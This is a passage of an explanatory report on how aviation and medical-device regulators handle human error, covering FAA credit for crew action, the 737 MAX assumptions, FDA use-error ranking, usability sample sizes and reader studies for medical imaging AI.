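The manufacturer consults engineers, pilots and human factors specialists, and considers experience with similar aircraft. It also has to consider what would happen if the crew disconnected the wrong generator or did nothing. In complex situations, it may need to confirm the specialists' conclusions in a simulator or in flight. The FAA does not specify how many crews must take part or what share of them must succeed.

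If the crew can recognize the warning and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume the crew will complete the required action. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the equipment. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety tasks, and the flight manual should describe it. The FAA also warns manufacturers not to use crew action in place of sound system design.

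The FAA limits how often an alarm may be out of order, but it sets no such figure for errors by the pilots who hear it. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the combination of that failure and a broken alarm must be extremely improbable. For a generator that overheats once in 100,000 flight hours, the alarm could be out of order on no more than one in 10,000 of those occasions.

The first check would be difficult for software that gives advice, because a plausible but wrong recommendation may not trigger an alert the way an overheating generator can trigger a sensor. The FAA recognizes misleading information as a type of failure, and it prefers automatic monitoring to periodic crew checks for finding hidden faults. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer should not rely on pilots to notice bad advice if a practical and reliable monitor could detect it.

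### What full credit does to the calculation

Suppose the generator overheats once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the resulting fire would destroy the aircraft. If the crew always disconnects the generator in time, the main effect of the failure is a sudden increase in workload. The manufacturer can then classify the failure as major, and 10⁻⁵ per hour is acceptable for that class.

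If crews fail to disconnect the generator once in 100 times, the rate of catastrophe is

$$10^{-5} \times 0.01 = 10^{-7} \text{ per flight hour}$$

which is 100 times the limit. The result depends heavily on how often crews fail.

| How often the crew fails | Catastrophes per flight hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Never (full credit) | 0 | Accepted as a major failure |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ | At the limit |
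| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 100 times the limit |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times the limit |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 30 overheated generators annually. If crews responded incorrectly to one in 100 of these, the fleet would lose about three aircraft a decade. At the one-in-a-billion limit, it would lose one about every 330 years. Several years of successful responses would therefore not show that assuming full credit was safe.

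Few human actions could meet the error probability of 1 in 10,000 that the limit implies. The NRC's typical range for operator errors after an accident begins goes no lower than that. CARA, the method for air traffic controllers, gives an error probability of 0.0004 for responding to a unique, trusted alarm. That probability would produce 4 × 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour, just outside the factor of three that the FAA accepts as "on the order of" its limit. If the FAA required such estimates, manufacturers would have to add automatic protection in many places where they now rely on the crew, or the agency would have to relax the limit.

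Full credit for crew action also affects the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. If the manufacturer assumes that the crew will act, a fault that would otherwise destroy the aircraft may count as only major, and the rule then no longer applies to it.

The FAA defends its overall approach by pointing to airliners' safety record in service. That record is good evidence that crews usually correct familiar failures, but it is weaker evidence about a new system whose failures crews have never encountered. The FAA now also tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. If the result would be severe, the design may need better warnings and the manufacturer may need to evaluate the crew's response more closely, but the FAA still does not require a probability of crew error.

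### Designing for the errors that crews will make

In 1988 the FAA assumed that crews would act correctly because it required aircraft to be designed to minimize dangerous crew errors. EASA made these design requirements more explicit in 2007 with CS 25.1302, a certification specification for flight deck equipment. The FAA has a similar rule.

CS 25.1302 requires that crews have the controls and information they need, in a form that is clear and quick enough to use, and that they can tell what effect their actions have had. The equipment must behave predictably and let them intervene. As far as practicable, it must also let them manage the errors that manufacturers can reasonably expect in service. The specification does not cover lapses of skill in manual flying or errors made in bad faith.

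EASA acknowledges in its guidance that even healthy, alert and well-trained crews make mistakes. This is consistent with treating their actions as certain to succeed only if good design lets crews catch nearly all their serious mistakes. Manufacturers do not have to measure whether it does. EASA also notes that manufacturers have sometimes won approval for features known to contribute to error by arguing that training or procedures would compensate. It now considers that argument often inappropriate.

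The manufacturer begins by working out how new equipment would change the crew's tasks. It then agrees with EASA on which features need extra scrutiny, based on three characteristics:

- Novelty: whether the feature uses new technology, requires unusual procedures or changes what the crew is responsible for.
- Complexity: how much information the crew has to use, for example, or whether one knob has several modes.
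- Integration: how far the feature depends on other systems or affects them.

A new but simple feature will probably need less scrutiny than one that is new and complex. An AI system that recommended where to divert in an emergency would probably need a great deal of scrutiny, even without EASA's separate guidance on AI. More scrutiny means more rigorous evidence, such as a realistic simulator trial in addition to a review of drawings, but not a lower permitted error rate, because CS 25.1302 does not set one.

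Manufacturers can also go too far in preventing errors. In guidance quoted by GAMA, the FAA says it does not want so many guards on an engine's shutdown control that the crew cannot use it quickly in an emergency.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes tested the practice of giving crews full credit. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, false data from a sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and respond promptly. That classification allowed MCAS to act on data from a single sensor.

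The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate aircraft, examined these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". The NTSB found that the crews faced several alarms and alerts at the same time. The faulty sensor also set off a false stall warning that shook the control column.

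Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but the tests did not reproduce everything that happens when the sensor fails. Air101 (2019) quotes Dana Schulze, an NTSB official, as saying that the tests did not cover all the alerts pilots might face and that Boeing did not evaluate the "actual scenario" of the two crashes. The FAA's guidance had allowed this. It permitted assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

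The Lion Air aircraft had the same failure on its previous flight, when a crew with a third pilot in the cockpit landed safely. Crews failed to recover in two of the three known cases. Three cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they are enough to show that the assumption of full credit was badly wrong for this failure. If crews failed only once in 100 times, the chance of two or more failures in three cases would be about 1 in 3,000.

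It is less certain that a human error probability would have prevented the crashes. An analyst who imagined the same simplified failure that Boeing simulated could have produced a reassuringly low figure. But an analyst who had to enter a figure would have seen how much depended on it. If the failure occurred once in 100,000 hours, even one missed response in 1,000 would have put the aircraft at ten times the limit. That result might have led someone to ask for a second sensor or a more realistic test.

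None of the NTSB's seven recommendations asked the FAA to require a probability for crew error. The first was for Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts taken into account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) lists others: changes to design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as assumed, similar reviews of most other passenger aircraft, and "robust tools and methods" for validating assumptions about pilots. The NTSB also wanted aircraft to show pilots more clearly which action to take first when several alerts appear.

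Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Section 115 led the FAA to emphasize that manufacturers should clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times. The FAA's 2024 circular cites this instruction and adds response time to what manufacturers should consider before taking credit for crew action. It also says such credit should be consistent with service experience and human factors evaluations. The 1988 edition contained neither point.

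The FAA drew some of the changes from recommendations that a working group made in 2010, so the crashes did not cause all of them. Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule issued with the circular, the information crews receive about unsafe conditions must now let them act "in a timely manner". Boeing and the Brazilian and Canadian regulators had requested that wording.

A manufacturer can still assume that the crew will carry out an action if that action passes the three checks. Those checks do not mention several alarms sounding at once, the problem the NTSB emphasized, although the FAA has separate guidance on alerts.

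### The manufacturers' own method

GAMA reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes and found in 2023 that manufacturers had no known industry guidance on analyzing crew errors. It published its voluntary guide in December 2024 and submitted it to the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators. A Boeing employee chaired the working group, and most of the other members came from companies that build aircraft or their equipment. The members had relevant expertise, but they also had an interest in a method that their companies' designs could pass.

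The analysis has four main steps.

1. Break the crew's work into tasks and identify how each could go wrong. One published list has 11 types of error, such as acting too late, turning a knob the wrong way or using the wrong control.
2. Describe what would happen if nothing prevented or corrected the error, and rate its severity on the FAA's scale.
3. Identify design features and crew practices that would block the error, help the crew correct it or limit its effects. Check that they would be available and effective.
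4. Rate the severity again. Major or less is acceptable; hazardous or catastrophic is not.

For example, a pilot might select reverse thrust in flight, which could be catastrophic. If an interlock blocks the command, the error has little effect and the design passes. A guard over the control would not change the severity rating, because it makes the error rarer but no less harmful.

GAMA lets a manufacturer consider likelihood only if an error is still hazardous or catastrophic after the manufacturer has taken every practicable measure to reduce its severity. The manufacturer can then argue that guards, distinctive shapes or confirmation steps mean the error is no longer "reasonably expected in service". GAMA lists conditions that make errors more likely, such as time pressure, rarely practiced tasks, boredom and complex automation the crew must monitor. Simple displays and thorough training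 make errors less likely.

These are performance shaping factors, but GAMA uses them to reach a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability, and does not say how rare an error has to be before the answer is no. Suppose pilots make a certain mistake once in 100,000 flights. In a fleet of 1,000 airliners each making four flights a day, it would happen about 15 times a year. In a fleet of 20 business jets each making 300 flights a year, it would happen about once in 17 years. A manufacturer could reasonably expect the error in the first fleet but not in the second, although the pilots are equally reliable.

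The definition of "reasonably expected" is also open to dispute. In FAA and EASA guidance, it includes errors that have occurred in service with similar equipment. GAMA repeats this definition but later says that an error seen in service does not automatically qualify, because the crew may have been poorly trained or may not have followed procedures. That is a fair reason to investigate an incident, but a manufacturer could also use it to dismiss inconvenient evidence.

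GAMA gives no acceptable severity for errors that crews make while responding to an equipment failure. It reasons that the failure already has its own severity, which the crew's error cannot reduce. For these errors, manufacturers have only the general requirement to minimize errors that could create additional hazards. GAMA also recommends analyzing one error at a time, so its method may miss cases in which one misunderstanding leads to several wrong actions. A pilot's late or mistaken response to MCAS would have been an error made during an equipment failure, so GAMA's method would have set no acceptable severity for it.

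## Medical devices: ranking use errors by severity instead of probability

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects medical device manufacturers to look for possible use errors and rank them by the harm they could cause, but not to estimate how often they will happen. A use error is an action or omission that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend and the user did not expect. The user may be a surgeon, a patient at home or the technician who cleans the device.

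### Why severity comes first

In its non-binding guidance document *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA concludes that severity is a more meaningful basis than probability for deciding which use errors to eliminate or reduce. It reasons that probability is "very difficult to determine for use errors", and that many use errors are discovered only by watching people use the device.

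Nobody can estimate the probability or severity of an unforeseen error, so such errors alone are not a reason to rank by severity. But once an error has appeared in a test, a doctor can usually say how badly it could hurt a patient. Estimating how often it will happen could still take thousands of observations.

The FAA shares this doubt but lets aircraft manufacturers assume that pilots will act correctly. The FDA instead wants device manufacturers to assume that serious use errors will happen, and to change the design if they can.

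The FDA's approach departs from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a use error, the probability of harm is the human error probability multiplied by the probability that the error leads to harm. If a patient misreads a glucose meter once in 1,000 readings, and one misreading in 50 leads to a harmful dose of insulin, the probability of harm is 0.001 × 0.02, or one in 50,000 readings.

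Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of harm lists the possible consequences and uses the list to decide which risks to reduce. In its companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971, ISO (2020) lets the manufacturer assume a reasonable worst case if the harm could be severe, which may mean setting the probability to 1. Doing that for every use error would leave severity as the only way to rank them, which is roughly what the FDA recommends. However, ISO treats an unknown probability as an exception, while the FDA treats it as normal for use errors.

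The international usability standard, IEC 62366-1, is closer to the FDA's position. Under its European edition, *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2015), manufacturers describe the sequences of use that could lead to harm, then test either all of them or a subset chosen by severity.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines risk as ISO does, with probability included, and does not explicitly adopt the FDA's position. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error as far as possible, considering the device's ergonomics, the place of use and the users' knowledge and training, but it does not require a human error probability. A company that sells in both the EU and the US can therefore estimate probabilities where it has data and still choose its test scenarios by severity. Casus Consulting, which advises on EU device law, notes that manufacturers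 monitor harm after a product's release to keep their risk estimates accurate. This monitoring can in principle correct a guess made before launch, although users do not report every mistake.

### From tasks to critical tasks

The manufacturer begins with a use-related risk analysis, a table of everything users do with the device and what could go wrong. For a glucose meter, the FDA lists seven tasks, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the result. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), two members of the FDA's human factors team, presented the recommended columns in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*. An invented entry for the meter might read as follows.

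| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Read the displayed value |
| Possible use error | Takes yesterday's stored result for today's |
| Hazardous situation | Injects insulin when blood sugar is already low |
| Potential harm | Loss of consciousness |
| Severity | Serious |
| Critical task? | Yes |
| Risk control | Show stored results on a separate screen, with the date |
| How to validate the control | Simulated use with a stored result in the memory |

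A task is critical if doing it incorrectly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, which includes compromised medical care. The manufacturer usually defines the severity scale. This gives the manufacturer some discretion over which tasks are critical, because a task is not critical if its potential harm is rated less than serious.

To find possible errors, the FDA suggests searching complaint files and databases of incidents with similar devices, and watching people use those devices at work. It does not consider expert brainstorming sufficient, because experts often fail to foresee use errors. Manufacturers should therefore also run early tests (formative evaluations) with anything from a rough mock-up to an advanced prototype. The company's own employees can take part, and testers can ask participants to think aloud. The FDA warns against using the results to estimate how often errors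 will occur, since participants may be unrealistically careful or well trained.

When an early test reveals a problem, the best remedy is a design that makes the error impossible, such as a connector that fits only the correct port. Guards and alerts come next. The FDA ranks labels and training last because a user may not have the manual at hand, and people forget what they have learned.

### A test without a pass rate

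Development ends with a validation test, in which representative users do realistic tasks with the finished design. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. It considers groups distinct if they do different tasks or differ in ways that would affect how they use the device. Nurses and patients count separately, as do adults and children, so the recommended minimum for a device used by both nurses and adult patients would be 30 participants.

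Test participants should normally live in the United States and should not work for the manufacturer. They get the same training real users would get, if any, and then wait before the test so that they can forget some of it. They do not think aloud during the test, because real users wouldn't. The manual is available if real users would have it, but nobody tells participants to read it.

The test covers every critical task, and the manufacturer defines success for each beforehand. Speed counts only if it matters clinically, as with a defibrillator. Observers record errors and close calls, in which a user makes a mistake but corrects it in time. They then interview participants about every error and difficulty.

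In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. They say in interviews that the options on the screen confused them. Two others who made no error mention the same problem, which also helps to identify the fault. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the error. The manufacturer does not need the original failure rate, which would have been 20% if 15 people had taken part.

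According to the FDA, the test results should show no errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could eliminate or reduce. The test is not meant to "establish acceptability with respect to numerical acceptance criteria". A single failure may therefore force a redesign, while several may be acceptable. In another example, several users of a glucose meter read the warning to disinfect the finger before pricking it, but do not do so. They explain that disinfecting is "just not how I do it". The FDA would accept the remaining risk because a new design would probably not change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection.

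Manufacturers cannot address a serious use error by promising more training or clearer instructions unless they provide data showing that these work. They also cannot postpone correcting a fixable design flaw until the next version.

### What 15 users can show

If each user has a probability *p* of failing at a task, the chance that 15 users in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. The upper 95% limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

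$$(1-p)^{15} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

A test with no failures is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of 18%. This limit applies separately to each task and each group of users. One failure in 15 is compatible with any rate from about 0.2% to 32%.

The same formula gives the chance that an error will appear at all.

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance that at least one of 15 makes it |
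|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 79% |
| 1 in 20 | 54% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The test is good at exposing flaws that cause many users to make errors, but poor at exposing those that affect only a few. If a device has millions of users, an error that one in 1,000 of them makes could still hurt a lot of people.

The number 15 comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, which the FDA summarizes in its guidance. Faulkner tested a piece of software with 60 people of varying experience, then compared the share of known problems that samples of different sizes would have found. Samples of five people found 86% of the problems on average, but the worst of 100 such samples found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average by only two percentage points.

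Faulkner's result supports testing 15 users as an efficient way to find common problems, but it is weak evidence about rare ones, because the known problems were presumably those that the 60 participants had encountered. If one user in 1,000 would make a certain error, there is only a 6% chance that any of 60 people would make it, so it would probably not have been counted. The percentages also count a trivial annoyance the same as a dangerous flaw. The FDA acknowledges that no formula can easily give the correct sample size for a device, and calls 15 a "practical minimum".

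Finding flaws and estimating error rates also call for different samples. Suppose one in ten users of a glucose meter has eyesight damaged by diabetes, and half of those users misread the display, while nobody else does. The overall error rate is 5%. Fifteen users picked at random have a 54% chance of exposing the problem. If the manufacturer deliberately includes five people with damaged eyesight among the fifteen, the chance rises to 97%, but the expected share of participants who misread the display is 17%, more than three times the true rate. The second sample is better for finding the flaw, and the FDA recommends including people with a representative range of such limitations.

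### The missing probability column

Critics of ranking by severity alone can point out that it treats rare and common errors alike. For example, people might use a device a million times a year, making one error once in 1,000 uses and another once in 10 million. If either error kills the patient one time in 100, the first would cause about ten deaths a year and the second about one every thousand years. Both tasks would be critical because the errors have the same severity. A frequent error that causes only minor harm would not make its task critical.

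The order in which use errors are ranked doesn't matter if the manufacturer can fix both flaws cheaply, but it does if one fix makes another error more likely. For example, a confirmation screen might prevent a rare overdose but delay treatment in an emergency. A designer cannot weigh these two risks without some idea of how often each would happen.

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) raised a narrower objection to the FDA's 2022 draft, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*. The FDA defined use-related risk as a combination that included probability, but its table for analyzing that risk had no column for probability, so ISPE argued that the table was a hazard analysis, not a risk analysis. ISPE also found it confusing that the FDA recommended failure mode and effects analysis, which normally includes probability, after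 repeatedly saying that probability does not apply to human factors. ISPE mainly wanted the FDA to change the name or clarify the role of probability, rather than add a column.

The table Fiala and Maiorana presented in July 2026 has separate columns for hazardous situations and harm, as ISPE had suggested. It still has no probability column, and the FDA still calls it a risk analysis. ISPE was right about the terminology, but renaming the analysis would not help a manufacturer compare a rare error with a common one.

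The best argument for the FDA's position is that manufacturers seldom have the data to estimate the probability of a use error. A test with 15 users would almost always show no errors, whether the probability was one in 1,000 or one in 10 million. Analysts would have to guess, and a manufacturer could use a low guess to justify leaving a dangerous flaw in place.

Under the FDA's approach, severity determines which errors the manufacturer investigates, but probability still helps determine which ones it may leave uncorrected. If a serious error remains after testing, the manufacturer has to show that it cannot practicably make the error any less likely and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. That comparison requires an unstated judgment about how often the harm will occur. Skipping the disinfectant, for example, is acceptable partly because an infected finger is uncommon.

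The FDA is more willing to set a numerical limit on hardware failures. In a draft guidance described in Citeline's *Injector Failure Guidance From US FDA Aims To 'Balance' Reliability And Feasibility*, the agency asked that injectors for emergencies such as severe allergic reactions fail no more than once in 100,000 attempts. If one user in 20 used such an injector incorrectly, 100,000 emergencies would involve about 5,000 use errors and, at the FDA's limit, one device failure. A validation test with 15 users would have nearly an even chance of observing no use errors.

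### What manufacturers have to submit

The FDA published the final version of its guidance on submissions in May 2026 and began to apply it on August 1. The draft had recommended validation results for every new device with a critical task. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains that this recommendation seemed to increase the number of devices that would need validation results, so the FDA added a fourth question to its flowchart.

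1. Is this a modification of an existing device? If not, go to question 3.
2. Does it change the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labels? If not, a short summary is enough (Category 1).
3. Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a modification add or affect any? If not, the manufacturer explains why (Category 2).
4. Do the interface's history and complexity, and the adequacy of existing risk controls, call for validation data? If so, the manufacturer submits a full report with test results (Category 3). If not, it explains why (Category 2).

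A new blood lancet has critical tasks but falls into Category 2 because it is simple and similar products have been on the market for years. Replacing the monochrome screen of an infusion pump's programmer with a color touchscreen falls into Category 3 because the interface is complex and such devices have a history of use errors. The fourth question therefore brings in some evidence about frequency, but only as one consideration among several. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that manufacturers of modified devices can sometimes submit a rationale instead of a new test, but should include objective evidence that the existing controls still work.

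The categories determine what a manufacturer sends to the FDA but don't change what it has to do during development. Binding quality rules, which incorporate the standard ISO 13485, require certain manufacturers to include usability in their design requirements. Lenz expects reviewers to keep asking for test results even when a company believes it doesn't have to submit them, and thinks inspectors may look at the results more closely.

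On August 3, 2026, the FDA revised its 2016 guidance. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the FDA listed three changes: new definitions, a shorter section on documentation and the removal of a report template. None of them affects the choice to rank use errors by severity instead of probability. In *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), Emergo by UL, another consultancy, also found the core expectations unchanged.

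The guidance on submissions does not cover combination products, such as a syringe sold already filled with a drug. For those whose main action comes from a drug or biological product, the FDA issued a separate draft, *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024). The FDA again asks for tasks, errors, harms and controls, but not probabilities. Under this draft, a task is critical if an error could cause any harm, not only serious harm, which makes many more tasks critical. The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider the effects of repeated errors. For example, missing a dose every week could leave a disease untreated, even though missing one may do little harm.

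### Devices that give advice

The FDA's definition of use error becomes harder to apply when software recommends a diagnosis or treatment. A use error has to differ from what the manufacturer expected, and device failure cannot be its only cause. If the manufacturer expects doctors to check each recommendation, a doctor who accepts a wrong one unchecked has made a use error. If it expects them to rely on the software, the same act looks more like a device failure. The manufacturer's description of the doctor's role therefore affects whether the risk analysis lists checking recommendations as a critical task.

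If it does, the validation test should include some wrong advice. Suppose 15 doctors each receive one wrong recommendation and all reject it. Up to 18% of doctors might still accept such advice. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, as many as 0.36% of cases could end in an uncaught mistake, even if doctors are as alert in practice as in the test. Studies that compare clinicians' accuracy with and without the software can measure its effect more directly.

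Fiala and Maiorana said the FDA has not defined "complex interface" partly because AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as one. But in one of the FDA's examples of Category 1, a manufacturer changes the algorithm of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. Because the screen, users and labels stay the same, the manufacturer can submit a short statement instead of new human factors test data.

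The change could still affect how well doctors catch the software's mistakes. A doctor who has learned that the old version reliably marks flat lesions may search for them less carefully. If the new version finds more lesions overall but misses more flat ones, that habit becomes dangerous, even though the user interface is the same.

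## Medical AI: measuring clinicians with and without the software

For some AI products that analyze medical images, such as mammograms, the FDA expects manufacturers to measure how often clinicians get the answer wrong, even though it considers the probability of a use error too hard to estimate. A binding rule requires the makers of certain image analyzers to show that readers, the people who interpret the images, perform better with the software. Makers usually show this with a reader study, in which several clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software.

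If readers overlook 20 of 100 known cancers, their miss rate is 20%. This rate is errors divided by opportunities, which makes it a human error probability under another name. Manufacturers can measure it because the errors are common, twenty people can read the same image, and a biopsy can usually show who was right. These conditions don't hold for a nurse who presses the wrong key on an infusion pump once in 10,000 uses. For errors like that, manufacturers use the usability test with 15 users, which has no pass rate, to look for flaws in the design.

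### How a reader study works

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is non-binding guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities for a clinician to examine. If clinicians can consult the software at any time while studying an image, the test might run as follows.

1. The manufacturer collects images that its developers did not use to build the software, with more diseased cases than a clinic would see.
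2. It establishes the truth about each case, for example from a biopsy or from clinicians who take no other part in the study.
3. Each reader interprets half the cases with the software and half without it.
4. At least four weeks later, when memories have faded, each reader interprets every case again the other way.

For each case, readers decide what to do, such as whether to call the patient back, and rate how suspicious the image looks, perhaps from 0 to 100. The decisions give the sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the readers catch, and the specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear. Analysts use the ratings to plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under that curve equals the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The area is 0.5 for guessing and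 1 for perfect separation.

The FDA recommends reporting the area under the ROC curve, or a similar summary, as part of the main result, along with sensitivity and specificity. A reader who simply flagged more cases would catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms, so sensitivity alone would exaggerate the benefit. The curve is based on readers' ratings, which do not determine what happens to patients, so the FDA also wants to see the readers' decisions.

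If software is meant only as a second look, readers can interpret each image alone and see the software's marks immediately afterward. This is quicker, but readers who expect the software's help may try less hard the first time, which inflates the apparent gain from using it. The FDA suggests withholding the second look for a random share of cases and telling readers which ones only after they have given their first answer.

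The guidance sets no minimum number of readers or cases and no minimum gain. The manufacturer has to justify its numbers and fix its criteria for success in advance. It rarely has to run the study in a working clinic. If 5 in 1,000 people screened have cancer, a study that needed 100 cancers would have to enroll about 20,000 people. The FDA therefore accepts previously collected images, but warns that readers may behave differently when they sense that disease is common or know that no patient depends on their answer.

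### What each class of software has to show

The binding requirements are special controls, which apply to a particular class of device. Four classes cover most image-reading AI.

| Class of software | What it does | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Medical image analyzer | Marks possible breast lesions, lung nodules or tooth decay | Readers perform better with it |
| Diagnostic software | Scores a suspicious finding that the reader has selected | Readers perform better with it |
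| Detection and diagnosis | Does both | Readers detect or diagnose better with it, plus results for the software alone |
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to scans that may be urgent | Triage is effective, plus results for the software alone |

Makers of triage software usually do not need a reader study. They instead report the software's own sensitivity and specificity and how quickly it sends an alert, because a clinician will still read every scan. That reasoning is weaker if clinicians start to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

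For detection software, the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) covers testing the software alone and when a manufacturer should also test it with readers. Testing the software alone is easiest to defend when a manufacturer updates a product already shown to help readers, and the new version's marks look the same and appear at the same point in the reading. The FDA lists the timing, appearance and number of marks among the factors that can affect readers. A new version that found more cancers but made three times as many marks could still worsen readers' performance.

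In 2018 the FDA authorized OsteoDetect, the first product in the detection and diagnosis class, which marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays. Twenty-four clinicians read 200 cases with and without the software. With it, their sensitivity rose from 74.7% to 80.3%, their specificity from 88.9% to 91.4%, and the area under the curve from 0.840 to 0.889. They missed about a fifth fewer fractures with the software, but still missed about one in five. The manufacturer had to show that the software improved performance, but did not have to bring the miss rate below a set limit.

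The gain was similar for Overjet PARL Assist, which looks for dark areas around the roots of teeth that can indicate infection. Innolitics, a consultancy that summarizes FDA documents, reports that the area under the curve rose by 0.048, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.066. Readers comparing a diseased image with a healthy one would rank the diseased image as more suspicious in about five more of every 100 pairs with the software than without it.

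### When the average rises and the safety net weakens

A reader study can show a gain even if readers have become worse at catching the software's mistakes. These invented results are for 100 cancers.

| Cancers | Found without the software | Found with the software |
|---|---|---|
| 85 that the software marks | 70 | 81 |
| 15 that the software misses | 10 | 5 |
| All 100 | 80 | 86 |

The readers find six more cancers with the software, so the product passes. But they now overlook two out of three of the cancers the software misses, up from one out of three, because they have started to treat an unmarked image as a healthy one.

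The breakdown matters most if the software later performs worse than it did in the study, for example on images from an unfamiliar scanner. If readers kept the same habits, they would do worse with the software than without it once it missed more than about 28% of cancers. Nobody could calculate that threshold from the overall rise from 80 to 86.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA asks for results broken down by factors such as lesion type, size and location, scanning equipment and the patient's other diseases, but not by whether the software was right. A reviewer could still request that breakdown, and it would take little extra work because the manufacturer already has each reader's answers with and without the software, and the correct answer for every case.

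The 15 cancers that the software missed in the example are too few to estimate precisely how often readers catch its failures. With 24 readers, they would yield 360 readings with the software, but the result would still depend heavily on which 15 cancers were included. The FDA advises against adding cases to the study based on how the software performed on them. That is sensible for the main result, which a manufacturer could otherwise distort, but a set of known software failures, reported separately, would give a better estimate of how often readers catch them.

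### Would radiologists notice a fault?

In October 2025 the FDA received a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, to exempt some products in all four classes from premarket review. Most of these products reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The petition argued, among other things, that radiologists looking at the images themselves would readily detect changes that affected safety.

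On April 1, 2026, the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that a patient's true disease state may not be known until a wrong output has already led to a misdiagnosis. A doctor reading a screening mammogram, for example, often cannot tell a correct mark from a false alarm without a biopsy. The FDA also did not accept a company's earlier clearances as proof that its next product would work. Over several years, it had put every submission in one category of image-reading software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the companies had won authorization before.

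The FDA's refusal is consistent with the requirement for reader studies. Software can improve radiologists' average performance even if they cannot recognize its individual mistakes, so evidence of that improvement does not show that they can catch those mistakes. The FDA did not accept that radiologists could monitor the software just because they were qualified and had the images in front of them.

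### Testing whether clinicians understand the output

Reader studies suit software whose output can be checked against a right answer. For AI devices more generally, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on what to include in a marketing submission and how to manage the software over its lifetime. The agency put the final version on its list of lower priorities for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, it moved the guidance to its top list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Manufacturers were still working from the draft at that point.

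In *What FDA's AI-Enabled Device Guidance Means for Human Factors Engineering*, Curtis (2025) explains that the draft distinguishes performance validation, which shows that the model works as intended, from human factors validation, which shows that users can operate the device and interpret its output. Curtis, who works for a human factors consultancy, reads the draft as requiring some usability evaluation for every AI device, even one without critical tasks, because users might misread the output. Because the guidance is non-binding and still a draft, this would be an expectation rather than a requirement, but it would go further than the FDA's usual approach.

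Emergo by UL's *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-Enabled Software Functions* notes that the draft emphasizes evaluating the human and the AI as a team. In its example, the maker of a tool that predicts sepsis should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert. This test could expose a confusing screen, but it would not measure how often clinicians reject false alerts, because a clinician who can explain an alert may still follow it when busy. Emergo by UL also suggests displaying the AI's confidence and making users check outputs below a threshold. That protects patients only if the AI's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong.

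*Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, is a practical guide meant to make these risks easier to assess. Rebecca Mathias, Stephen Gilbert and colleagues in Dresden, Oxford and Geneva wrote it. They conclude that approval requirements only partly address such risks, according to EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden institute where Gilbert's team works. They identify seven key risks and recommend ways to cover them in the documents that manufacturers already prepare. The next step is to test the recommendations in practice, according to TU Dresden (2026).

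### Advice that the FDA does not review

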